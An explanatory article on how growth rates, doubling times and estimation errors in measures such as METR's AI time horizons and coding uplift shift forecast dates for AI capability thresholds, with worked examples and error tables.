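# How growth rates and estimation errors shift forecast dates for AI capability thresholds

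## How a growth rate turns into a date

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are extrapolations. A forecaster takes a measurable quantity that has been growing exponentially, such as the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, and calculates when it will reach a chosen threshold if the trend continues. The threshold is the level at which the forecaster considers a capability to have arrived. The quantity's current value, its growth rate, and the threshold determine the forecast date.

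The best-known trend of this kind was first published in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart with helping to win advocates for a slowdown in AI development, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Other forecasters use much the same arithmetic to extrapolate AI companies' revenue, the speed-up that programmers get from AI, or scores that pool the results of many tests.

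### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when every year multiplies it by the same number, its annual growth factor. Something that starts at 1 and has an annual growth factor of 10 reaches 10 after a year, 100 after two years and 1,000 after three. Shorter periods compound in the same way. Half a year at that pace multiplies the quantity by about 3.2, the square root of 10, because two half-years have to multiply together to give ten. (Fivefold growth in half a year would mean 25-fold growth over the whole year.)

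The doubling time, which is the time the quantity takes to double, expresses the same speed in another way. If the doubling time is T months, a year holds 12/T doublings, and so

annual growth factor = 2^(12/T).

Converting an annual growth factor into a doubling time requires a logarithm. The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log2, is the power of 2 that gives that number, so it counts doublings. For example, log2(8) is 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by log2 of the annual growth factor. The base-10 logarithm counts factors of ten, or orders of magnitude, and one order of magnitude equals about 3.32 doublings.

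| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Annual growth factor | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.33 | 10.1 | 1.00 |
| 5 months | 2.40 | 5.3 | 0.72 |
| 7 months | 1.71 | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 24 months | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.15 |

Annual growth factors can make a change of pace look bigger than it is for dating purposes. Halving the doubling time squares the annual growth factor, so a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6, roughly a halving, raises annual growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold. The time needed to reach a threshold depends on the number of doublings per year, which has only about doubled, so progress is about twice as fast rather than three times as fast, as the growth factors might suggest.

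This is also why charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a chart, and the line's slope is the logarithm of the annual growth factor. A forecaster can then extend the line with a ruler to see when it reaches the threshold.

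### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An AI system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The human time is a proxy for the task's difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon does not measure how long an AI system can work on its own. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

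Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and their procedure has three stages.

METR began by timing people on 170 tasks. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a set of files. Others took an hour, such as writing a short program to rearrange data, and the longest were engineering projects of eight hours or, in a few cases, more. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to a time. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. David Rein, one of the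 METR researchers behind the paper, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that some people take much longer than others, and METR did not want the slow ones to dominate the figure. Some tasks have no usable human times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the lengths in the 228-task suite METR used later are experts' estimates.

Next came the AI systems. Kwa and colleagues ran each one about eight times on each task, scored every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve is logistic, meaning that it falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. With a little rearranging, Kwa and colleagues' formula for the chance of success on a task of length t is

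chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The fitting procedure picks h and β separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures fit a β of about 1. With β at 1, the formula gives a success rate of 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, on a task a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. The rate is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, on a task twice as long as the horizon, and about 11% on an eight-hour task. An AI system's success rate therefore falls fairly gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon.

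In the last stage, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date. For systems released from 2019 to early 2025, the line showed horizons doubling every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons were about five times shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 213 days. More recent systems have improved faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, based on METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

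METR's horizon estimates don't depend on models' release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the estimates could have followed any shape when plotted against those dates. They fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which indicates exponential growth. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the data up to March 2025 (a hyperbolic curve rises to infinity at a finite date), and the exponential fitted much better than either. This is good evidence that past growth was exponential, but weaker evidence that it will stay so, since no known law requires the trend to continue.

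The meaning of a forecast date depends on what the horizon measures. A model with a 50% horizon of about two hours may still succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of a capable newcomer who lacks a regular employee's background knowledge. A long task must also be one that can't be split into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the work between them.

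Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder to achieve than others. When Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data, they let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take whatever shape fitted best. The fitted relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both steps are tenfold. An extrapolation treats the two steps as equal. That is reasonable if doublings have come at a steady pace for a long time, but the definition of the measure does not imply that they will.

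Two other measures appear often in AI forecasts. Uplift is how many times faster a kind of work goes with AI help, so an uplift of 2 means the same work takes half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. It covers a wider range of tasks than the time horizon, but its points, unlike hours, have no everyday meaning.

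### From the gap to the date

Write Q for today's value of a measure, g for its annual growth factor and K for the threshold. After t years of steady growth, the measure stands at Q × g^t. It reaches the threshold when

Q × g^t = K.

Dividing both sides by Q gives g^t = K/Q. Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplication, t × log(g) = log(K/Q), and so

years to threshold = log(threshold / today's value) / log(annual growth factor).

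Any base of logarithm will do, as long as the top and the bottom use the same one. In base 2, the top line is the gap between today's value and the threshold, counted in doublings, and the formula becomes simpler still:

time to threshold = gap in doublings × doubling time.

The threshold and today's value appear in the formula only as a ratio, and only inside a logarithm. The doubling time multiplies everything.

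Suppose the best AI systems have a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and the threshold is one month of human work, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 working hours. Three doublings would bring the horizon to 128 hours and a fourth to 256, so reaching 167 hours takes between three and four doublings, or more exactly log2(167/16) = 3.38. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon reaches the threshold after 3.38 × 3.6, or about 12 months. At 7 months per doubling, it takes about 24 months.

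If the threshold is instead a work-year of 2,000 hours, the ratio rises to 125, which is 6.97 doublings, and the waits become about 25 and 49 months. Making the task twelve times as long only about doubles the wait.

The 16-hour starting point is a round number used for convenience, and today's best systems are past it. METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it used until May 2026. Locating the point of 50% success requires many tasks that the AI system fails, and METR (2026) had already noted that the suite held relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Faisal reported in November 2026 that, on METR's newer and longer tasks, the leading models manage work that takes a person about a week. If we start from a 40-hour week and keep the 3.6-month doubling time, models would reach work-month tasks in about 7 months and work-year tasks in about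 20.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues worked through an example that started from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and used a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a horizon of one work-month, or 10,020 minutes, requires a 257-fold increase, which is almost exactly 8 doublings. At 218 days each, these take about 4.8 years, counted from o1's release. Forecasters can easily count from the wrong date. If they measure a model some months after its release and count from the day of the measurement, their forecast date will be too late by that many months.

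Forecasters can also run the trend backwards, halving the horizon for each doubling time. In the AXRP interview, recorded in late September 2025, Rein put the current horizon at about two hours and the doubling time at seven months. That gives one hour in late February 2025, 30 minutes in late July 2024 and 15 minutes at the end of December 2023. Rein, calculating aloud, put the last two in spring 2024 and the middle of 2023, several months too early. Running a trend backwards is an easy way to test it, because the earlier values are already known.

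If a measure is already logarithmic, the time to reach a threshold can be calculated without a logarithm, by dividing the points remaining by the points gained each year. The ECI is roughly logarithmic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, assumes in its model that every tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into building an AI system) adds the same number of ECI points. In August 2026 it estimated that the leading score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, a threshold 30 points higher would be two years away.

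### When two growing things multiply

Often the quantity of interest is a product. The power of an AI system depends on its training compute and also on how efficiently the software turns compute into ability. Forecasters multiply the two to get "effective compute". If one factor grows by a factor of a each year and the other by a factor of b, the product grows by a × b. On the logarithmic scale,

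log(a × b) = log(a) + log(b),

so the logarithmic growth rates add.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that compute doubles every 12 months and software efficiency every 6. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their doublings add. Compute doubles once a year and efficiency twice, so effective compute doubles three times a year, which is eightfold annual growth and a doubling time of 4 months. In doublings per month, the sum is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. Adding or averaging the doubling times themselves gives the wrong answer. The average, for example, is 9 months, but effective compute has to double faster than either compute or efficiency alone.

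The same method can convert a growth rate in one measure into a growth rate in another. AI Futures Project forecasters observed that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. With the ECI rising 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold a year, which matches the pace they report for Anthropic over several years. Their median estimate of current growth was lower, at five- to sevenfold a year, because they expected revenue growth to slow soon. The conversion is only as good as the link between the two measures, and this link leaves out, for example, changes in the share of compute that companies use to serve customers.

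### A forecast from three numbers

The AI Futures Project's simplest model uses all of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set out to date a milestone they call Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. They had earlier dated it by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and they were not sure that any finite horizon would correspond to it. They switched to coding uplift because they thought its threshold was much easier to estimate.

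The simple version has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates for them were:

- a present coding uplift of 2x;
- a doubling time of 5 months for the quantity (uplift minus 1);
- an uplift of 20x at the arrival of Automated Coder.

Uplift minus 1 is 2 − 1 = 1 today and has to reach 20 − 1 = 19. That takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, growth from August 2026 would take about 21 months and reach the threshold in May 2028.

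Subtracting 1 from uplift leaves the part that AI contributes, because an uplift of 1 means that the work takes as long as it would without AI. Uplift itself cannot have been growing exponentially for long, because a steady exponential traced far enough back drops below 1, which would mean that AI used to slow people down. Uplift minus 1 can follow an exponential back indefinitely, because it gets closer to zero without uplift ever falling below 1.

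The estimated doubling time depends on whether growth is measured in the whole uplift multiplier or only in the part above 1. In Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The whole multiplier grew 3.2-fold, or 1.7 doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 4 months. Extending that trend back by one more doubling time gives an uplift of about 0.6x, which would mean that AI had slowed programmers to about 60% of their normal speed, and nobody suggests that it did. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 2 months.

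Subtracting the 1 matters less as uplift gets larger. On Kokotajlo's numbers, uplift rises from 2 to 3, 5, 9 and then 17, with each step taking five months. The first step increases uplift by half, and the last nearly doubles it. A forecaster who forgot the subtraction and applied the 5-month doubling time to uplift itself would count log2(20/2), or 3.3 doublings, and would forecast a date of about the start of 2028, four or five months too early.

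None of the three inputs is a clean measurement. For the present uplift, Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found only 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's April 2026 survey gave the highest figure, 4x. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate is 1.7x, which covers AI research work as a whole and not only coding. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement about how to weigh these estimates.

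The 5-month doubling time is also a judgement. The 2-month figure from the surveys is almost certainly too short, because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model that was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend on the ECI. Treating the model as if it had come out when the trend predicted spreads the same growth over roughly a year and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The surveys also aren't perfectly comparable, because the 1.25x is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x is a geometric mean. Employees may well overrate their own company's product, though a constant exaggeration would distort the growth rate much less than the level. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to 5 months mostly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

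The project's full model gives 32x in its median case, but the authors chose 20x because that model ignores that a company can also use AI to complete coding tasks inefficiently. One reader of the post questioned the whole idea of such a threshold, arguing that however much AI speeds up human programmers, the speed-up does not show that it could produce anything without them, which is what Automated Coder is about. The objection has some force, because a tool that makes people twenty times faster might still depend on them for a small part of the work. The likely reply is that this dependence would limit uplift, since the human part would become the bottleneck long before the total speed-up reached 20x. How well that reply holds depends on how small the human part can become without disappearing, and a survey of today's programmers cannot determine that.

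The model also keeps the doubling time fixed all the way to the threshold. Its authors consider this a fair approximation while Automated Coder is still far off, but they expect growth to speed up as the milestone gets near. They also no longer expect Automated Coder in May 2028. By November, new evidence about the pace of progress at Anthropic had led them to expect an even more demanding milestone, an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers, during 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

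## Why a tenfold error moves the date by about a year

Kokotajlo puts today's coding uplift at 2x, while other estimates range from 1.04x to 4x. Most forecasters work from numbers about as uncertain as these. But the formula for the date uses the logarithm of today's value, so even a large error in that value moves the date by a limited, calculable amount.

### The size of the shift

Suppose a forecaster puts today's value at Q when the true value is Q/k, so the estimate is k times too high. This is a level error of factor k. With the threshold at K, the true gap in doublings is

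log2(K / (Q/k)) = log2(K/Q) + log2(k).

The forecaster counted only log2(K/Q) doublings. The other log2(k) doublings still have to happen, and each takes one doubling time, so

shift in the date = log2(k) × doubling time.

This formula includes neither the threshold nor today's value, so the error shifts the date by the same amount however far away the threshold is. In the earlier example, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 16-hour time horizon reached one month of work in 12 months and one work-year in 25. If the true horizon is only 1.6 hours, both waits grow by 12 months, to 24 and 37. If the true horizon is instead ten times the estimate, both dates come 12 months earlier.

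A level error can be thought of as an error about the current date. If a measure grows tenfold a year, a forecaster who overestimates today's AI tenfold is in effect describing next year's AI, so every date in the forecast comes out a year early.

| Doubling time | Shift from a 2x error | Shift from a 10x error | Shift from a 100x error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
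| 7 months | 7 months | 23 months | 47 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 80 months | 159 months |

A hundredfold error shifts the forecast date only twice as far as a tenfold error. But a tenfold error moves it by a year at the fastest growth rate in the table and by almost seven years at the slowest.

Misjudging the threshold has the same effect. If the true threshold is k times higher than the forecaster assumed, the ratio of the threshold to today's value is again k times larger, which adds the same log2(k) doublings. For example, raising the uplift threshold for Automated Coder from 20x to 32x raises uplift minus 1 from 19 to 31, which delays the date by about three and a half months at Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time.

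Errors in today's value and in the threshold can add up or cancel out. If today's value is ten times too high and the threshold ten times too low, the forecast is two years early at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If both are ten times too high, the errors cancel and the date is right.

Errors in the threshold and the measured time horizon cancel most readily when both use the same unit. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues in METR's own code than the people who maintained it. METR's time horizons are close to contractor time, so this gap doesn't affect a forecast whose threshold is a month of a contractor's work. If the threshold is a month of work by someone who already knows the code, the forecast mixes two units, and its date is 8 to 15 months too early at 3.6 months per doubling, or 16 to 29 months too early at 7 months.

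Applying a forecast to a different kind of work can shift the date further. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, than for software tasks. A forecast that used the software horizon for visual computer use would be 19 to 24 months too early at the 3.6-month doubling pace, if horizons in both fields grow equally fast. METR did find similar exponential trends across fields, though at different levels.

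### Two years in 2025, one year in 2026

When METR announced the time horizon in March 2025, it argued that its forecasts were robust because the trend was steep. If the absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten, it said, the arrival date would change by only about two years. The formula gives the same result. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, which take 704 days, or 1.9 years, at a doubling time of 212 days.

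Kwa and colleagues write in the caption to their main chart that, even with a tenfold error, the trend predicted that in under a decade AI would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The arithmetic supports this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon was 5.3 doublings short of a 40-hour week, or about 37 months at 7 months per doubling. If that horizon was overestimated tenfold, the wait grows by 23 months, to five years.

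At the 3.6-month doubling time measured since, the same tenfold error shifts the forecast date by about 12 months, because faster growth covers a factor of ten in less time. This doesn't depend on METR's measurements getting better, and in some ways they have become worse.

Thomas Kwa, who wrote the January note for METR, considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any one model's exact horizon. A comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives an example in which using stronger human performers as the baseline changed the horizon estimates considerably, but moved the estimated arrival of human-level software ability only from early to late 2026.

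### What the argument assumes

For a level error to shift the date by log2(k) doubling times and do nothing else, all of the following must be true:

- The error is a constant factor, the same for old and new AI systems and for short and long tasks.
- The measure grows exponentially, at a rate the forecaster knows.
- The threshold is a finite number on the scale that the forecaster is measuring.

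If every horizon since 2019 is ten times too high, correcting the error lowers every point on the logarithmic chart by the same distance, and the slope of the line stays the same. If the error is larger for recent systems than for old ones, the slope is wrong as well, and the formula understates the damage. (A gap between benchmark tasks and real work that widens over time would cause the same trouble.)

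There are reasons to doubt that the error is constant. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry of METR estimated how much random error in the tasks' human times had distorted the results. It had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, but it seemed to have inflated those of the strongest later models. In his own note, Kwa reports a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so if METR's estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

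Nguyen and Fithian warn that the same problem could arise with tasks longer than METR's. The relation between human time and difficulty for AI may not stay the same for those tasks, so some future stretch of the scale could be unusually hard to cross, or unusually easy, like the one from 2 to 30 minutes.

The assumption about growth could also fail if the inputs to AI progress run short. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that the time horizon has grown in proportion to computing power. Using OpenAI's own compute projection, the paper's model puts a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend does. A level error would have to be about 4,000-fold to cause the same delay at a 7-month doubling time. Horizon growth has sped up since that projection, so no one has yet observed the slowdown, but the past data can't rule it out. In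 *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models to METR's results about equally well, and their forecasts differ widely.

Kwa thinks there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any intellectual work that people can, would have an infinite time horizon. If so, a steady exponential would never reach it, and there would be no date for a tenfold error to shift. Even a finite threshold can fall outside what METR's tasks measure, because they are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require working with other people. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with no help, or only with the usual feedback from a manager, because the suite had no tasks involving back-and-forth with a person.

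METR's newest tests go somewhat beyond self-contained coding. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One such task is weak evidence of when models will manage it. But a forecaster whose threshold requires that sort of judgement can't assume that the coding horizon differs from the relevant horizon by a constant factor until someone has shown that the two rise together.

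### How large the errors are

So far "tenfold" has been a round number. Several people have tried to measure how wrong the time horizons might actually be.

Barry's note for METR is the most detailed attempt. He considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second of human work to about 30 hours, so the horizon depends heavily on which kinds of task are common at each length. This often leaves the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

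The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When Barry altered its results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make those failures less improbable, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

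Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine learning engineering problems of a kind that Opus 4.6 is especially good at. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not done so, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks responsible. Barry took the drop mostly as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter, which seems right, since most other models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%.

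Barry also estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' guesses within a factor of four. Errors this large do not simply average out. The tasks with the longest estimated times are likely to be overestimates, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

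*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, focused on this last problem. METR's method treats each task's human time as exactly known. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time, and included the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

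The factor of 2.3 is closer to a bad case than a typical one, because it requires the people METR timed to be unusually slow, or unusually fast, across the whole suite, and ordinary differences between individuals would partly average out. But it agrees well with Barry's separate estimate of the spread, a factor of about 2.2. The finding about the doubling time has an exception that the author could not test. If METR's stronger performers tended to take on the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could change.

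The widest range for a single model is METR's own confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. When METR enlarged the suite in January, only 31 of its tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more. Joel Becker of METR said in an interview that adding or removing one task could have turned an estimate of about 14.5 hours into 8 or 20 (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). At 3.6 months per doubling, one task could therefore make the forecast date three months later or nearly two months earlier.

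The table converts the other errors into months.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift at a 3.6-month doubling time | Shift at a 7-month doubling time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 2x either way | 3.6 months either way | 7 months either way | METR |
| Shape of the curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2.2 months later | up to 4.4 months later | METR |
| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 2.7 months later | 5.2 months later | METR |
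| Random error in human times | about 30% lower | 1.9 months later | 3.6 months later | METR |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3x either way | 4.3 months either way | 8.4 months either way | ErnestScribbler |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.3–2.0 months earlier | 2.5–3.9 months earlier | ErnestScribbler |
| Low end of Opus 4.6's interval | 5.3 hours instead of 12 | 4.2 months later | 8.3 months later | Cotra |
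| High end of Opus 4.6's interval | 66 hours instead of 12 | 8.9 months earlier | 17.2 months earlier | Cotra |

At the recent pace, most of the errors, taken singly, shift the date by less than five months. The rows overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. Barry combined two of the corrections by using only private tasks and adjusting for random error in the human times. METR's usual curve then gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half the original 12 hours but delays the date by only about four months. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is 12 times the bottom, slightly more than the tenfold error in METR's original claim, and that range corresponds to 13 months.

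A forecaster can also avoid some of this error by starting from the trend line instead of the latest model. The line averages over many models, so one lucky result on a few long tasks affects it less. Using the line doesn't reduce errors that all the models share, such as those caused by slow human performers.

Coding uplift is much more uncertain than the time horizon. The lowest and highest estimates of uplift minus 1 are 0.04 and 3, a factor of 75 apart. At Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time, the choice between them moves the forecast date for Automated Coder by 31 months, which is longer than the 21-month wait he calculated.

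### When a year is the whole forecast

The main weakness of the robustness argument is that a one-year error, though minor in a twenty-year forecast, is as large as the forecast period when the threshold is expected in a year.

Dividing the shift by the length of the forecast shows how general the problem is. Both contain the doubling time, which cancels:

shift / forecast wait = log2(k) / log2(K/Q).

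Faster growth therefore shortens the error in months but doesn't change its share of the wait. A work-month is slightly more than ten times as long as 16 hours, so a tenfold error is about as long as the wait itself, at 12 months out of 12 with faster growth or 23 out of 24 with slower growth. METR's two-year error of 2025 looked modest because the thresholds were further off. It was about 40% of the wait in Kwa and colleagues' example, which started from o1 and needed eight doublings to reach a work-month.

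Today's growth rate hardly ever produces a twenty-year forecast, in which a one-year error would matter little. A measure that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 10^20 in twenty years, and no threshold in use is anywhere near that far away. Twenty-year forecasts come from slow growth. If the doubling time is 24 months, twenty years is ten doublings, and a tenfold error moves the date by nearly seven years.

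A tenfold error matters most for the nearest thresholds, because a shift of about a year is large relative to the wait. If the 40-hour horizon that Faisal reported in November is correct, AI will reach tasks that take a person a month of work in about 7 months. If 40 hours is ten times too high, the wait is 19 months. If it is ten times too low, AI passed the threshold between four and five months ago.

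## Errors in the growth rate

A level error shifts every date in a forecast by the same number of months. An error in the growth rate shifts distant dates more than near ones, because it recurs at every doubling. Suppose the threshold is N doublings away, and the forecaster uses a doubling time of T months when the true one is T′. The forecast wait is N × T and the true wait is N × T′, so

shift in the date = N × (T′ − T).

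Ten doublings take 3 years at 3.6 months each and 5.8 years at 7 months each. A forecaster who wrongly used the shorter doubling time would give a date 34 months too early. Over two doublings, the same mistake would make the date only about 7 months too early.

A rate error changes every wait by the same percentage, while a level error changes longer waits by a smaller percentage. If doublings take 25% longer than the forecaster thinks, a one-year wait and a ten-year wait both become 25% longer.

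The table starts from the 40-hour horizon that Faisal reported in November 2026 and uses a doubling time of 3.6 months. The last three columns show how many months each error adds to the wait.

| Threshold | Doublings away | Forecast wait | True doubling time is 4.5 months | True doubling time is 7 months | Today's horizon is 10x too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 2.1 | 7 months | +2 | +7 | +12 |
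| One work-year | 5.6 | 20 months | +5 | +19 | +12 |
| Ten work-years | 9.0 | 32 months | +8 | +30 | +12 |
| A hundred work-years | 12.3 | 44 months | +11 | +42 | +12 |

The two kinds of error compound, because the doublings that a level error adds also take longer than expected. If the estimate of today's horizon is ten times too high and doublings take 7 months, the work-year horizon arrives 42 months late, whereas the separate delays in the table add up to 31 months.

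Overestimating the growth rate also shifts the forecast date more than underestimating it by the same amount. A doubling time of 3.6 months is 3.33 doublings a year, so ten doublings take 36 months. They would take 51 months with one fewer doubling a year and 28 months with one more.

### When a rate error outweighs a level error

The two errors shift the date equally when N × (T′ − T) equals log2(k) × T, the shift from a level error of factor k. Solving for the distance gives

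break-even distance in doublings = log2(k) × T / (T′ − T).

For a tenfold level error at a 3.6-month doubling time, log2(k) × T is 12 months. If the true doubling time is 4.5 months, each doubling adds 0.9 months of delay, and the delay reaches 12 months after about 13 doublings. If it is 7 months, each doubling adds 3.4 months, and the delay reaches 12 months after 3.5 doublings.

Thirteen doublings would take the horizon from 40 hours to nearly 200 years of work. A work-year is only 5.6 doublings away, and Kokotajlo's uplift threshold was 4.25 doublings away. For thresholds this close, a tenfold error in the level shifts the forecast date more than assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months when it is actually 4.5.

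But most of the measured errors in the time horizon are closer to twofold than tenfold. A twofold error shifts the date by one doubling time, or 3.6 months, and the break-even distance falls to 4 doublings if the true doubling time is 4.5 months and to about 1 if it is 7 months. With realistic level errors, an error in the growth rate can therefore shift the date for a one-work-year threshold more than the level error does. How much more depends on the error in the doubling time, and published estimates of the time horizon's doubling time differ by more than a factor of two.

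### Estimates of the doubling time

In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons double every 212 days. It noted at the time that they might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that this faster figure was based on only six models.

Most of the later estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with the enlarged task suite. METR gave doubling times for the original and enlarged suites and for several starting years. The blog *AGI Progress Journal* recorded how the figures changed after METR added the February 2026 models. The most recent estimate is a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Faisal reported from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

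| Doubling time | Interval | Models in the fit | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days (7.0 months) | 171–249 days | 2019 to early 2025 | original |
| 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days | 2019 to late 2025 | original |
| 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days | 2023 to late 2025 | original |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days | 2023 to late 2025 | enlarged |
| 109 days (3.6 months) | – | 2024 to late 2025 | original |
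| 89 days (2.9 months) | – | 2024 to late 2025 | enlarged |
| 123 days (4.0 months) | 100–149 days | 2023 to February 2026 | enlarged |
| about 110 days (3.6 months) | – | up to the November 2026 update | newer and longer |

METR rounds doubling times of both 212 and 196 days to "7 months", but the 16-day difference adds up to more than five months over ten doublings.

### New models, new tasks or a different starting year

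Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from something other than faster AI progress, although someone who saw only those rows might conclude that progress had doubled in speed between March 2025 and November 2026.

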